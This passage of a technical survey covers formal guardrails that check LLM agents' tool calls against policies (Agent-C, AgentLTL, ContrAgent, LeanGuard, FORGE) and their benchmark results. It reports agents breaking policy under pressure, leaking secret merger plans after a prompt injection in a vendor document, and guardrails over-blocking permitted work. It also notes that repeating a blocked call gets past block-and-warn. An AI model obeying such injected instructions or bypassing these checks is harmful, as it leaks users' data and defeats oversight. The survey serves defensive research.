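is satisfiable, where the double brackets stand for the translation into logic. The first part fixes the events up to and including the proposed call and leaves all later events open. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some continuation of the trace complies with the policy. No continuation can add an identification to the past, so Agent-C refuses to open the laptop order. Under the rule `After(open, close)`, by contrast, it allows the agent to open a file, since a later `close` would satisfy the rule.

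Such a continuation only has to be logically possible, so it may still fail in practice. The tool that closes the file may not be working, or the customer may refuse to give information that a required call needs. *Soteria* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having the agent write a complete plan, then proving before the first step that the plan cannot get stuck and that every possible run complies with the policy.

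Agent-C forbids rules in which a tool's output could complete a violation. A `Before` rule may refer to the output of the earlier call, but an `After` rule may not depend on what a later call returns. Every violation that can no longer be repaired therefore ends in a proposed call, which Agent-C can refuse. This restriction matches the theory of Basin and colleagues, in which a gate can observe tool results but cannot prevent them.

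Many of these policies don't need a solver. If a policy has only `Forall` and `Before` rules, a call is acceptable exactly when the extended trace already satisfies them, and tables like MonPoly's would be enough to check that. Z3 can also fail to reach a verdict, because no algorithm can decide all formulas that combine quantifiers, text and arithmetic. Kamath and colleagues limited it to two minutes. Their algorithm accepts a call only if Z3 finds the formula satisfiable, so a timeout leads to a refusal, which is safe but may block a permitted call.

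### Backtracking and re-prompting

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, using probabilities to choose each one. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can access these probabilities. It can delete the tokens of a rejected call, make the same violation less likely, and let the model continue from the point before the tool's name without processing the whole prompt again.

Companies that offer closed models don't provide all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt and ask for a new call. In both cases, no tool runs until the solver has accepted the call, so the guarantee is the same.

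Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The token counts are averages per invocation of Agent-C. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completed without violating the policy.

| Tasks | Method | Utility | Input tokens | Output tokens | Rejected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | backtracking | 42.11% | 4,156 | 359 | 18 |
| Retail | re-prompting | 36.52% | 5,437 | 600 | 257 |
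| Airline | backtracking | 39.27% | 3,885 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline | re-prompting | 36.73% | 6,522 | 899 | 498 |

Agent-C's solver checks whether a call satisfies the constraints, but if it doesn't, the model has to find an alternative that does. *MENTOR* (2026), a later system that combines temporal logic with an SMT solver, can also use the solver to search for argument values that satisfy the constraints.

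### When retries run out or a duty remains

Agent-C allows a fixed number of attempts per call. If none succeeds, it runs a harmless tool called `emit_error`, which adds an error message to the model's next prompt. The agent can then try something else, such as asking the customer for an email address.

If the model writes a message instead of a tool call, Agent-C checks whether the run may end. It appends an end marker, which rules out any further calls, and queries the solver again. If the agent has opened a file and not closed it, the `After` rule is now unsatisfiable, so Agent-C ends the run with an error but doesn't close the file.

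Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends without this error complies with the policy. For a duty such as closing a file, this guarantees that Agent-C will detect an omission, but not that the agent will close the file.

### Results on τ-bench

τ-bench is a suitable test because, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out, some of its tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that company policy forbids. Without a gate, compliance depends entirely on the model. Kamath and colleagues used all of its retail and airline tasks and added 34 adversarial ones, in which a customer pushes for something the policy forbids. The agents were three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all from 2025.

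For the Qwen3 models, the researchers compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard. DynaGuard is a language model that checks an agent's output against a policy written in English. The tested version had about 8 billion parameters and received the full policy document. All three guardrails rejected calls that they classified as violations. Conformance is the share of runs without a policy violation.

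| Guardrail | Average conformance, Qwen3 models |
|---|---|
| none | 37.79% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% |
| Agent-C | 100% |

DynaGuard also blocked so many calls that the agents completed little work. On the retail tasks with the largest Qwen3 model, utility was 9.57% with DynaGuard, 25.52% with no guardrail, 37.39% with AgentSpec and 53.31% with Agent-C. On the airline tasks with the same model, utility was slightly higher with AgentSpec (38.67%) than with Agent-C (35.83%).

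The comparison with AgentSpec depends on how well Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules, so the gap may reflect those rules as much as the framework. They argue that systems like AgentSpec can't express conditions on the tools' data, but one of AgentSpec's Python checks could in principle look up who owns an order.

Without a guardrail, the closed models' average conformance in the abstract is 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. These averages combine ordinary and adversarial tasks, which gave very different results.

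| Model and tasks | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Conformance, adversarial tasks | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.04% | 23.53% | 76.52% | 80.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.00% | 47.06% | 42.00% | 43.54% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.88% | 70.59% | 71.01% | 73.62% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.33% | 78.43% | 38.00% | 42.84% |

The two conformance columns are for agents without a guardrail. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row. Across all ordinary tasks in the table, average utility rose with Agent-C from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The ICLR 2026 listing of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives these averages, but the December 2025 abstract gave higher ones that don't match the paper's tables.

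Agent-C can raise utility because a task counts towards it only if the agent also complied with the policy. A run that reached the right result by a forbidden route scores zero. When Agent-C makes the agent identify the customer first, the same task can count as a success. The measure doesn't show separately how often Agent-C blocked legitimate work.

In the 17 adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guardrail violated the policy in 13 and carried out the harmful request in 5. In one task, it tried to send a refund to PayPal although the customer had paid by credit card. With Agent-C, no agent carried out a harmful request. This result depends less on the rules than the conformance score does, because the researchers listed the harmful calls for each task by hand. However, the only attackers were persistent or dishonest customers, and the tests didn't include instructions hidden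 in tool results.

With the largest Qwen3 model, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without a guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. Agent-C therefore increased the time by 44%. With the smallest model, it more than doubled the time for retail tasks, from 149 seconds to 331. These times cover the whole conversation, so they don't measure how long the solver takes to check a call.

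No one seems to have independently replicated Agent-C's results yet. Newer models may well break fewer rules without a guardrail, but Agent-C's conformance score should depend less on the model because the check enforces the rules.

### What 100% conformance covers

Here, a trace conforms if it satisfies the formal policy. Agent-C runs a call only if the solver accepts it, so the theorem predicts a score of 100%, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Whether the agent followed the company's actual policy depends on several other things.

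The data queries must return correct answers, and those answers must still be correct when the tool runs. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data. In a real shop, a warehouse might ship an order after the check finds it pending but before the cancellation runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) notes that AgentSpec, Progent and solver-based gates all check an action when the agent proposes it. To close this gap, the cancellation tool would have to recheck the order's status in the same database transaction as the cancellation.

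Agent-C is weaker at checking approvals. The retail policy in τ-bench requires the customer's consent before any change to an order, but τ-bench has no tool that records it. Kamath and colleagues added one called `action_confirmed`, and the rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier call to it. But the model makes this call itself, so it could call `action_confirmed` without asking the customer, cancel the order and still score 100%. If the researchers also required this call from unguarded agents, some of the violations they counted may have been cases in which the customer agreed but the agent didn't record it.

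The customer's messages would be better evidence. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs and found that in 52.5% of them, a user message explicitly gave permission before the agent changed any data. A gate could generate the approval event from such messages, but it would have to identify which action the customer had agreed to.

The formal rules can also be weaker than the English ones. The retail policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text `gift_card`, so by itself it would allow a refund to a card that doesn't exist or that belongs to someone else. The refund tool might still reject such a card. The adversarial tasks would not have revealed the problem, because the customer asks for PayPal in both tasks about diverted refunds.

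Similarly, the policy limits each conversation to one customer, but the rule for opening an order would let an agent identify Sophia, open her order, then identify Ethan and open his. The one-customer limit therefore needs its own rule. Rules about tool calls can't express other parts of the policy, such as the ban on making up information, because those parts concern what the agent writes to the customer.

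### Translating a policy from English

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules. They gave it the policy, descriptions of the tools and the available data queries, and an example rule with explanations. With these rules, Qwen3-8B achieved 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary customers rarely make requests that would expose a condition missing from a rule. The paper prints two versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile and presents both as correct. The handwritten version requires the agent to have identified that same customer. Claude's version, as printed, only requires the agent to have identified some customer, so an agent could identify Sophia and then open Ethan's profile.

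Claude's version also contains six extra conditions, each requiring the agent to open a profile before using a certain tool, such as the one that cancels orders. But the conditions are joined by "or", and each is automatically true if the agent never uses the tool it covers. This part of the rule therefore can't block anything unless the agent uses all six tools in one run.

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) report more difficulty with translation. They tried four methods on a 1,242-word airline policy.

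1. A language model wrote the formulas directly. They contained syntax errors and undefined symbols, and the solver couldn't use them.
2. The model received the solver's error messages and repaired the formulas. The syntax was now correct, but many essential conditions were missing.
3. A commercial tool from Amazon produced about 600 lines, which covered around 95% of the policy according to a language model that judged them. Many rules were still too weak.
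4. The researchers gave the same tool more specific instructions, then reviewed and corrected the output by hand. They used this version in their experiments.

One of the weak rules from the third attempt concerned cancellations within 24 hours of booking. In simplified form, it was

$$\mathit{within\_24h} \Rightarrow \mathit{may\_cancel}.$$

If the customer booked three days ago, the left side is false, so the formula is true whatever the value of $\mathit{may\_cancel}$. The solver can therefore set $\mathit{may\_cancel}$ to true, and the gate allows the cancellation. A person reading "you may cancel within 24 hours" understands that later cancellations are forbidden, but the formula must encode this explicitly, for example with $\Leftrightarrow$ in place of $\Rightarrow$. In a check of this kind, the solver can choose any value that the translation leaves open, including one that allows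 the call.

Two other systems automate part of the review. *MANTRA* (2026) generates compliance checks and a model of how the tools behave, then uses Z3 to find short traces on which they conflict. This can expose a mistake in either the checks or the model, but not the same mistake in both. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification and a program that checks it, along with a machine-checkable proof that the two agree. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches the English policy.

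### A solver check on values from the conversation

The gate that Winston and colleagues built also runs Z3 before each tool call. Agent-C queries the shop's data directly, whereas this gate uses a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the relevant values from the conversation and the call's arguments. This makes the gate easier to add to an existing system, because nobody has to write query functions, but the verdict depends on how GPT-4o interprets text that the customer partly controls. If the gate blocks a call, it reports to the agent which constraints conflicted and allows up to three new attempts.

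Winston and colleagues tested it on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The gate reduced the share of invalid calls among those that changed data from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without the gate, and did so more consistently over repeated trials.

The remaining 29% is consistent with Agent-C's 100% because the two studies measured different things. Kamath and colleagues checked traces against a formal policy. Winston and colleagues seem to have compared the agent's calls with those the benchmark expects, so a call could count as invalid even if it satisfied every formula.

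## AgentLTL and ContrAgent: duties that must be met later

Suppose a coding agent must run the tests after every edit but may choose when. In temporal logic, this duty is `always (edit → eventually test)`. This is a liveness property, so no prefix of a trace can violate it, because the agent could still run the tests later. A gate that can only refuse calls therefore cannot enforce it.

Three-valued temporal logic defines exactly when a monitor's verdict on a prefix is true, false or not yet known. The question, as *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) puts it, is whether all, some or none of the infinite continuations of a prefix satisfy the formula. For a prefix $u$ and a formula $\varphi$, the verdict is

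$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } u\sigma \models \varphi \text{ for every infinite } \sigma, \\ \text{false} & \text{if } u\sigma \not\models \varphi \text{ for every infinite } \sigma, \\ \text{not yet known} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Sometimes a later event settles the verdict. The formula `read until approve` requires an approval eventually and allows only reads before it. After three reads the verdict is still unknown, but an approval would make it true and an edit would make it false. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) calls a prefix good if the verdict is true, bad if it is false, and ugly if no further events can settle it. Researchers usually call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

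For the duty to test, every prefix is ugly. Whatever the agent has done so far, it could run tests forever, which satisfies the formula, or make one more edit and never test again, which violates it. A three-valued monitor would therefore never report that the duty had been satisfied or violated.

### The end of the session and deadlines

An agent's session usually ends, and linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) then gives a verdict on the complete trace. As in EAGLE, an *eventually* still pending when the trace ends counts as false. The trace `edit, test` thus satisfies the duty, and `edit, test, edit` violates it. LTLf is less suited to checking an agent that is still working. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that logics of completed traces don't suit monitoring, because a monitor sees only prefixes of a longer behaviour.

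A gate that applied this verdict to each prefix would refuse every edit, because the test that must follow an edit hasn't run when the agent proposes the edit. Like Agent-C, the gate should refuse a call only when no continuation of the trace can satisfy the formula.

A deadline creates such cases. In the following run, the agent must test within three calls of each edit.

| Step | Proposed event | "Eventually", if the session ended here | "Eventually", if it continues | "Within three calls" |
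|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | violated | not yet known | not yet known |
| 2 | read | violated | not yet known | not yet known |
| 3 | read | violated | not yet known | not yet known |
| 4 | read | violated | not yet known | violated |

The gate blocks the read at step 4, and the agent can still meet the deadline by running a test instead. However, under the stricter rule, an agent that needs five edits for one change would have to test the change before finishing it. The agent could also end the session at step 3 without testing, so the check at the end is still necessary.

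Sheffler (2025), in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, built an earlier detector for sequences of fixed length. Its language, Oroboro, borrows from the languages that hardware engineers use to check simulated circuits. In a demonstration with three agents, a weather agent hands greetings to a greeting agent, which must say hello and hand control back:

`xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather`

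If the first event occurs, the other two must be the next two events, so a verdict takes at most three events. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, Sheffler found no violations in ten runs. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 in two of the agents, the monitor flagged three runs out of ten. In one of those three, the greeting agent tried to hand control to itself. Oroboro reported these errors but did not block them.

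### AgentLTL's constraints and score

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one language both for rules that a gate can enforce and for duties that it can judge only at the end. AgentLTL combines the usual temporal operators with predicates about tool calls, such as these:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `CalledN(t, n, =)` | The agent called t exactly n times |
| `Before(t1, t2)` | The first call of t1 came before the first call of t2 |
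| `CalledWith(t, a)` | Some call of t had the arguments a |
| `BranchCalled(t1, t2)` | The agent called t1 and never called t2 |
| `WithinSteps(t1, t2, k)` | A call of t2 came within k steps of the first call of t1 |

These predicates describe the whole trace, which can mislead a policy writer. `WithinSteps(edit, test, 3)` starts counting at the first edit, so an agent that tests once in time satisfies it even if it never tests again. `Called(test)` is also true at every step if the agent ran a test at any point. If the duty to test used `Called` for both events, the trace `test, edit` would satisfy it. The writer needs a custom predicate that checks the call at the current step, which AgentLTL allows.

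Quantifiers range over finite lists taken from the trace, as in "the agent eventually writes back every file it reads". The tool substitutes each file into the formula and checks each resulting formula separately. If the list is empty, a "for all" formula holds automatically. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this with a rule that every file or function named in an answer must appear in source code the agent has read. The answer "I don't know" names nothing, so it passes.

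Each constraint $\kappa_i$ has a weight $w_i$. If $V$ is the set of violated constraints and $G_P$ the full set, the compliance score of a trace $\tau$ is

$$C(\tau, G_P) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{V} w_i}{\sum_{G_P} w_i}.$$

In the experiments, constraints on the overall order of calls have weight 4, those on the number of calls have weight 3, and those on exact arguments have weight 1. With one constraint of each kind, a run that gets only the order wrong scores $1 - 4/8 = 0.5$. A run can therefore score high despite a serious violation, whereas Agent-C's conformance rate counts only runs that break no rule.

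Before each call, AgentLTL checks the constraints that have a bad prefix. It checks the others after the run ends. Some constraints need both checks. For `BranchCalled`, a gate can block a call to the forbidden tool, but AgentLTL needs the complete trace to check whether the agent called the required one. A gate can also block calls beyond a maximum, but it can't prevent the agent from making too few.

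### Warnings and forced termination

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, ranging from 26 billion to about a trillion parameters, on 12 workflow templates at five levels of difficulty. In one template, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results. All the tools do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. The longest correct runs take 50 tool calls.

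Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, nothing intervened. Under *block-and-warn*, the gate blocked a violating call with a warning, but let it through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. Under *soft-block*, the gate blocked repeated calls too, and ended the run after three violations of the same constraint. Each table cell gives the average compliance score, then the share of correct answers.

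| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617; 32.5% | 0.717; 30.0% | 0.623; 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789; 50.8% | 0.961; 91.1% | 0.877; 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874; 43.3% | 0.829; 40.3% | 0.799; 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596; 55.6% | 0.867; 78.6% | 0.530; 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909; 98.9% | 0.896; 84.2% | 0.937; 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735; 94.4% | 0.823; 71.1% | 0.739; 64.4% |
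| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831; 82.8% | 0.891; 76.7% | 0.724; 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez report that it also raised accuracy by 1.9 points on average, but that average depends on large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other five models gave fewer correct answers than without a gate. Elkoussy and Perez describe soft-block as the worst setting for four models. By the figures above, it was worst for three models in compliance and five in accuracy, and every model answered fewer tasks correctly under soft-block than in the baseline.

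Enforcing constraints can raise compliance while lowering accuracy, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without a gate, the model answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but satisfied only 15% of the constraints on the overall order of calls. Arithmetic tools can produce the same number when called in a different order, so enforcing the order improved only compliance and reduced the number of correct answers. For a deployment or a medical check, the order may matter more than the answer.

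The gate may also have been stricter than the language requires. A constraint that certain calls occur in a given order somewhere in the trace has no bad prefix, because the agent can always make the whole sequence later. `CalledWith` has no bad prefix either. Yet these two kinds of constraint caused more than 90% of the warnings, so the implementation seems to have blocked some calls even though the agent could still have satisfied the constraint later.

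### Compliance as a training signal

The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, on 300 short tasks from 15 simplified templates. Half the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference sequence of calls.

They then tested the trained model on 39 tasks from two templates it had not seen in training. Accuracy rose from 7.7% (3 tasks) to 46.2% (18 tasks), and compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 because the model no longer cycled through tools without making progress. It still failed every task that combined nested loops with branches.

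The gains can't be credited to the compliance score alone, since the reward had two other parts, and Elkoussy and Perez trained only one model. Training also can't replace the gate, because a model with an average score of 0.803 still breaks rules regularly.

### ContrAgent's contracts

An agent may fail to run the tests because the test runner is down. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) separates such cases from the agent's own failures. Its system, ContrAgent, uses contracts, a method from the design of physical systems with embedded computers. Each contract pairs an assumption $A$ about the environment with a guarantee $G$ that the agent must meet if $A$ holds. Both are LTLf formulas, and a complete trace satisfies the contract if it satisfies $A \rightarrow G$.

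For the duty to test, $A$ could be "the test runner never reports an outage", and $G$ the duty itself. (The edit is not part of the assumption. It is a trigger inside the guarantee, which creates a new duty each time it occurs.) During a run, the contract has one of three values:

- IDLE: no continuation can satisfy the assumption. The runner has reported an outage.
- FAIL: no continuation can satisfy the guarantee, and the assumption may still hold.
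- ACTIVE: neither is the case. The agent may still owe a test.

If a contract's assumption held but its duty is still unmet when the session ends, the contract becomes FAIL. Xiao and colleagues point out that FORGE's Datalog policies, which lack temporal operators, can require an earlier event but not a later one.

ContrAgent updates a contract by rewriting its formulas after each event to leave only what is still required. Let $D$ be the duty to test. After an edit, the remaining requirement is "eventually test, and $D$". After a test, only $D$ remains. The computation needed for each update depends on the formula, not on the length of the trace. ContrAgent detects a violation when the formula simplifies to "false", though Xiao and colleagues note that this can happen later than the first event that made compliance impossible.

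### Conflicts between contracts

Organisations collect rules from many places, and some may contradict each other. Before a run, ContrAgent tests whether any trace can satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees in its library together. If not, it looks for minimal sets of contracts that conflict. Consider three rules:

- The agent must deploy at some point.
- It may deploy only after running a test.
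- It must never run a test.

Any two of them are compatible, but all three together are not, so ContrAgent would report the three as a conflict. It doesn't report sets whose assumptions contradict each other, because those contracts never all apply at the same time.

This test can miss conflicts that arise only in some runs. For example, one contract may require the agent to run tests after editing a file, while another forbids running tests after a code freeze. A session without any edits satisfies both, so the library passes. But if the agent edits a file after the freeze, it must run a test that the second contract forbids. ContrAgent checks each contract separately during the run, and neither contract alone rules out the edit. Agent-C checks the whole policy at once and would refuse the edit, because no continuation could satisfy both rules. *MENTOR* also looks ahead. It treats the run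 as a game between agent and environment, and marks every call after which the agent can no longer guarantee compliance.

### Supervision and reminders

During a session, ContrAgent works as follows.

1. It evaluates the predicates for the proposed call, including counters such as the number of refunds so far.
2. It rewrites the two formulas of every contract.
3. If the call causes a permanent violation, ContrAgent rejects it, restores the earlier state and tells the agent which contract was involved and, where possible, what to do next. A contract can also specify a safe replacement or a referral to a person.
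4. If the call is allowed, the tool runs. ContrAgent checks the result before the model receives it and can withhold it.
5. At the end of the session, it lists all pending duties and asks the agent to perform them. Any that the agent still leaves undone count as FAIL.

A duty tied to the next action is easier to enforce. If a test must immediately follow each edit, ContrAgent requires the test as soon as the edit goes through and rejects any other action.

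The reminder at the end doesn't force the agent to act. MENTOR goes further by treating the end of the session as a call named `done`, which it refuses while a duty is open. The gate can therefore prevent the agent from stopping early, but the agent may still use up its budget without meeting the duty.

### ContrAgent's results

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others.

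| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| no procedure | 91% | 32% |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With the procedure in the prompt, the agent refused more permitted tasks as the number of constraints grew. Its success rate on those tasks fell from 87% with one or two constraints to 18% with ten or more, while ContrAgent's stayed at 77% or above. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks and ContrAgent blocked 98%. However, ContrAgent's success rate on permitted tasks fell to 68% with this model, since a gate doesn't make the agent more capable.

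The contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded traces with forbidden outcomes. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to missing contracts rather than misread events. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers also work, so an independent test would be valuable.

In a replay of recorded AgentDojo attacks on 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. It used information from the benchmark about which recipients and other targets were legitimate for each task. A variant that learned contracts from the attacks reduced the share to 1.7%, but it was tested on the same attacks. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task.

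The contracts were also used to score 4,464 recorded τ²-bench runs. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but there was no task on which it did so without breaking a rule in at least one attempt. Most of this gap came from one minor rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was excluded, Claude 3.7 passed all four attempts without breaking a rule on 59% of retail tasks, 26% of airline tasks and 19% of telecom tasks. The retail figure is close to the score based on final state alone, but the other two are lower.

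These results don't separate out duties that an agent must meet later. Most violations that the contracts caught in the SOPBench recordings concerned values and thresholds, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how often a reminder at the end led an agent to meet its remaining duties. The evidence that ContrAgent works as a gate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it handles pending duties well.

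### What agents do after a refusal

In SOPBench's healthcare domain, ContrAgent lowered the completion rate for permitted tasks from 90% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues found that the agent received the refusal and could have tried again, but didn't.

In the AgentLTL experiment, models repeated a blocked call unchanged after only about 2% of the warnings. But any changed call counted as accepting the warning, even if it broke another rule. Gemma-4-26B accounted for most of the warnings but almost never improved its answers. Block-and-warn also lets a repeated call through, so an agent under an attacker's control can get past it by making the same call twice.

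MENTOR's experiments also show that agents told only that a call is blocked may keep proposing blocked calls until the task fails. MENTOR instead names a call that would make progress. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how much an explanation helps. Their gate, LeanGuard, checks calls against policies written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench.

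| Response to a forbidden call | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| no gate | 72.7% |
| bare refusal | 68.9% |
| refusal with the violated rule and a hint | 70.9% |

Agents recovered from 48 blocked actions when the refusal included an explanation, compared with 34 after a bare refusal. Explanations helped four of the five models, but the largest model completed 71.2% of tasks with them and 75.9% without them. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

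An explanation can't help an agent if there is no permitted way to complete the task. In a separate test on DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. That share stayed the same in the telecom domain, where harmless tasks didn't require changing data.

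Designers also have to decide how many times an agent can retry a call that breaks a rule. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a system that explains the violated rule, lets the model revise its call once and then runs the revised call immediately, which saves time but can let a bad revision through. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allow a fixed number of retries, then block the call permanently and send the full history to a person. That may be safer than ending the run. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a transaction can cause harm, for example if it has cancelled a customer's booking but not made the new one.

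## FORGE: Datalog policies over a graph of events

AgentLTL and ContrAgent, like the other gates described so far, treat the trace as one sequence of events. This works for a single agent making one call at a time, but when several agents run at once, the order of events in the log may depend only on timing. Suppose agent A reads a secret file and, a second later, agent B emails a customer. Under the policy "no send after reading a secret file", a gate that checks the shared log would block the email, even though A had passed nothing to B. If B had sent the email two seconds earlier, the gate would have allowed it.

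Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, replace the sequence with a graph. Their system, FORGE, records which earlier events may have influenced each new one, and evaluates policies on that record. (Earlier versions of the paper call the system PCAS.)

### Which event happened before which

FORGE's traces are only partly ordered. Event $u$ happens before event $v$, written $u \prec v$, in three basic cases:

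- Local order: the same agent, user or tool produced $u$ and then $v$.
- Message order: $u$ is a message that an agent received before it produced $v$.
- Tool order: $u$ is a tool call and $v$ is its result, or $u$ is a result and $v$ is a later event that uses it.

The relation is also transitive, so if $u \prec v$ and $v \prec w$, then $u \prec w$. Palumbo and colleagues adapted it from Lamport's relation of the same name for distributed systems. Two events $u$ and $v$ are concurrent if neither $u \prec v$ nor $v \prec u$ holds.

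A's read and B's email are concurrent. If A had sent B a message after reading the file, and B had received it before writing the email, a chain would lead from the file to the email. The chain would mean only that the file may have influenced the email, because A's message might have contained nothing secret.

### Datalog from the beginning

FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a declarative language that originated in database research. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. The fact `DependsOn(v6, v3)` means that event v6 depends on event v3. A rule derives new facts from existing ones:

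```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Two rules with the same left side are alternatives. An event is therefore tainted if it is an untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The second rule is recursive, so it can follow a chain of dependencies of any length.

A Datalog engine applies the rules to the known facts, adds the facts that follow, and repeats until nothing new appears. In plain Datalog this process always ends, because the rules only recombine names that already occur in the facts. For a fixed policy, the running time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts.

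Anything the engine can't derive counts as false, which gives "not" a meaning:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The engine must derive all approvals before applying this rule, or it might deny a call and then derive its approval. Datalog with stratified negation guarantees a suitable order by forbidding any definition that depends on its own negation.

### From two files to a refused email

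In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to summarise an external vendor's document. The document contains an injected instruction to send internal data to an outside address.

- v0: a system message configures the agent.
- v1: the user asks for the summary.
- v2: the agent calls `read_file` on the vendor document.
- v3: the file system returns the document with the injection.
- v4: the agent calls `read_file` on a sensitive internal file.
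- v5: the file system returns its contents.
- v6: the agent proposes an email to the outside address.

The policy adds a second label, which spreads in the same way as the first, and a rule that needs both:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

When the agent proposes v6, the engine has five relevant facts: `UntrustedInput(v3)`, `SensitiveInput(v5)`, `ExternalSend(v6)`, `DependsOn(v6, v3)` and `DependsOn(v6, v5)`. It derives the verdict as follows.

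| Step | Facts used | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v3 is an untrusted input | `Tainted(v3)` |
| 2 | v5 is a sensitive input | `HasSecret(v5)` |
| 3 | v6 depends on v3, which is tainted | `Tainted(v6)` |
| 4 | v6 depends on v5, which has a secret | `HasSecret(v6)` |
| 5 | v6 is an external send with both labels | `Deny(v6)` |

The gate would allow the email if the agent had read only the vendor document (step 4 would fail) or only the sensitive file (step 3 would fail). The policy is therefore more permissive than "no send after reading a secret file", but it doesn't stop an agent from leaking a secret by its own mistake.

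Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar attack with GPT-4.1-mini, which had access to top-secret merger plans. When only a prompt told it not to leak data, it sent the plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE enforcing this kind of policy, it tried to send them six times over five trials, and FORGE blocked every attempt. In a harmless version of the task, the agent sent its email in all five trials. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds.

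### From interception to verdict

FORGE wraps the functions that agent frameworks such as LangChain use to run tools, as well as two common Python libraries for web requests. The agent's own reasoning loop stays the same. For each proposed action, FORGE goes through these steps:

1. The wrapper suspends the action and identifies the message that led to it.
2. The gate collects facts about the action, about the user on whose behalf the agent is working, and about earlier events. It checks the user's credentials itself, so the agent can't simply claim a role.
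3. It waits until the Datalog engine's copy of the graph contains everything on which the action depends. Without this wait, the engine might miss a label because an update was still on its way.
4. The engine, an existing program called Soufflé, applies the policy.
5. If the engine derives `Deny`, FORGE blocks the action, even if it also derives `Allow`. If it derives only `Allow`, the action runs. If it derives neither, a default set by the operator applies.
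6. After a refusal, the agent receives an explanation and, in many cases, a suggestion for what to do instead.

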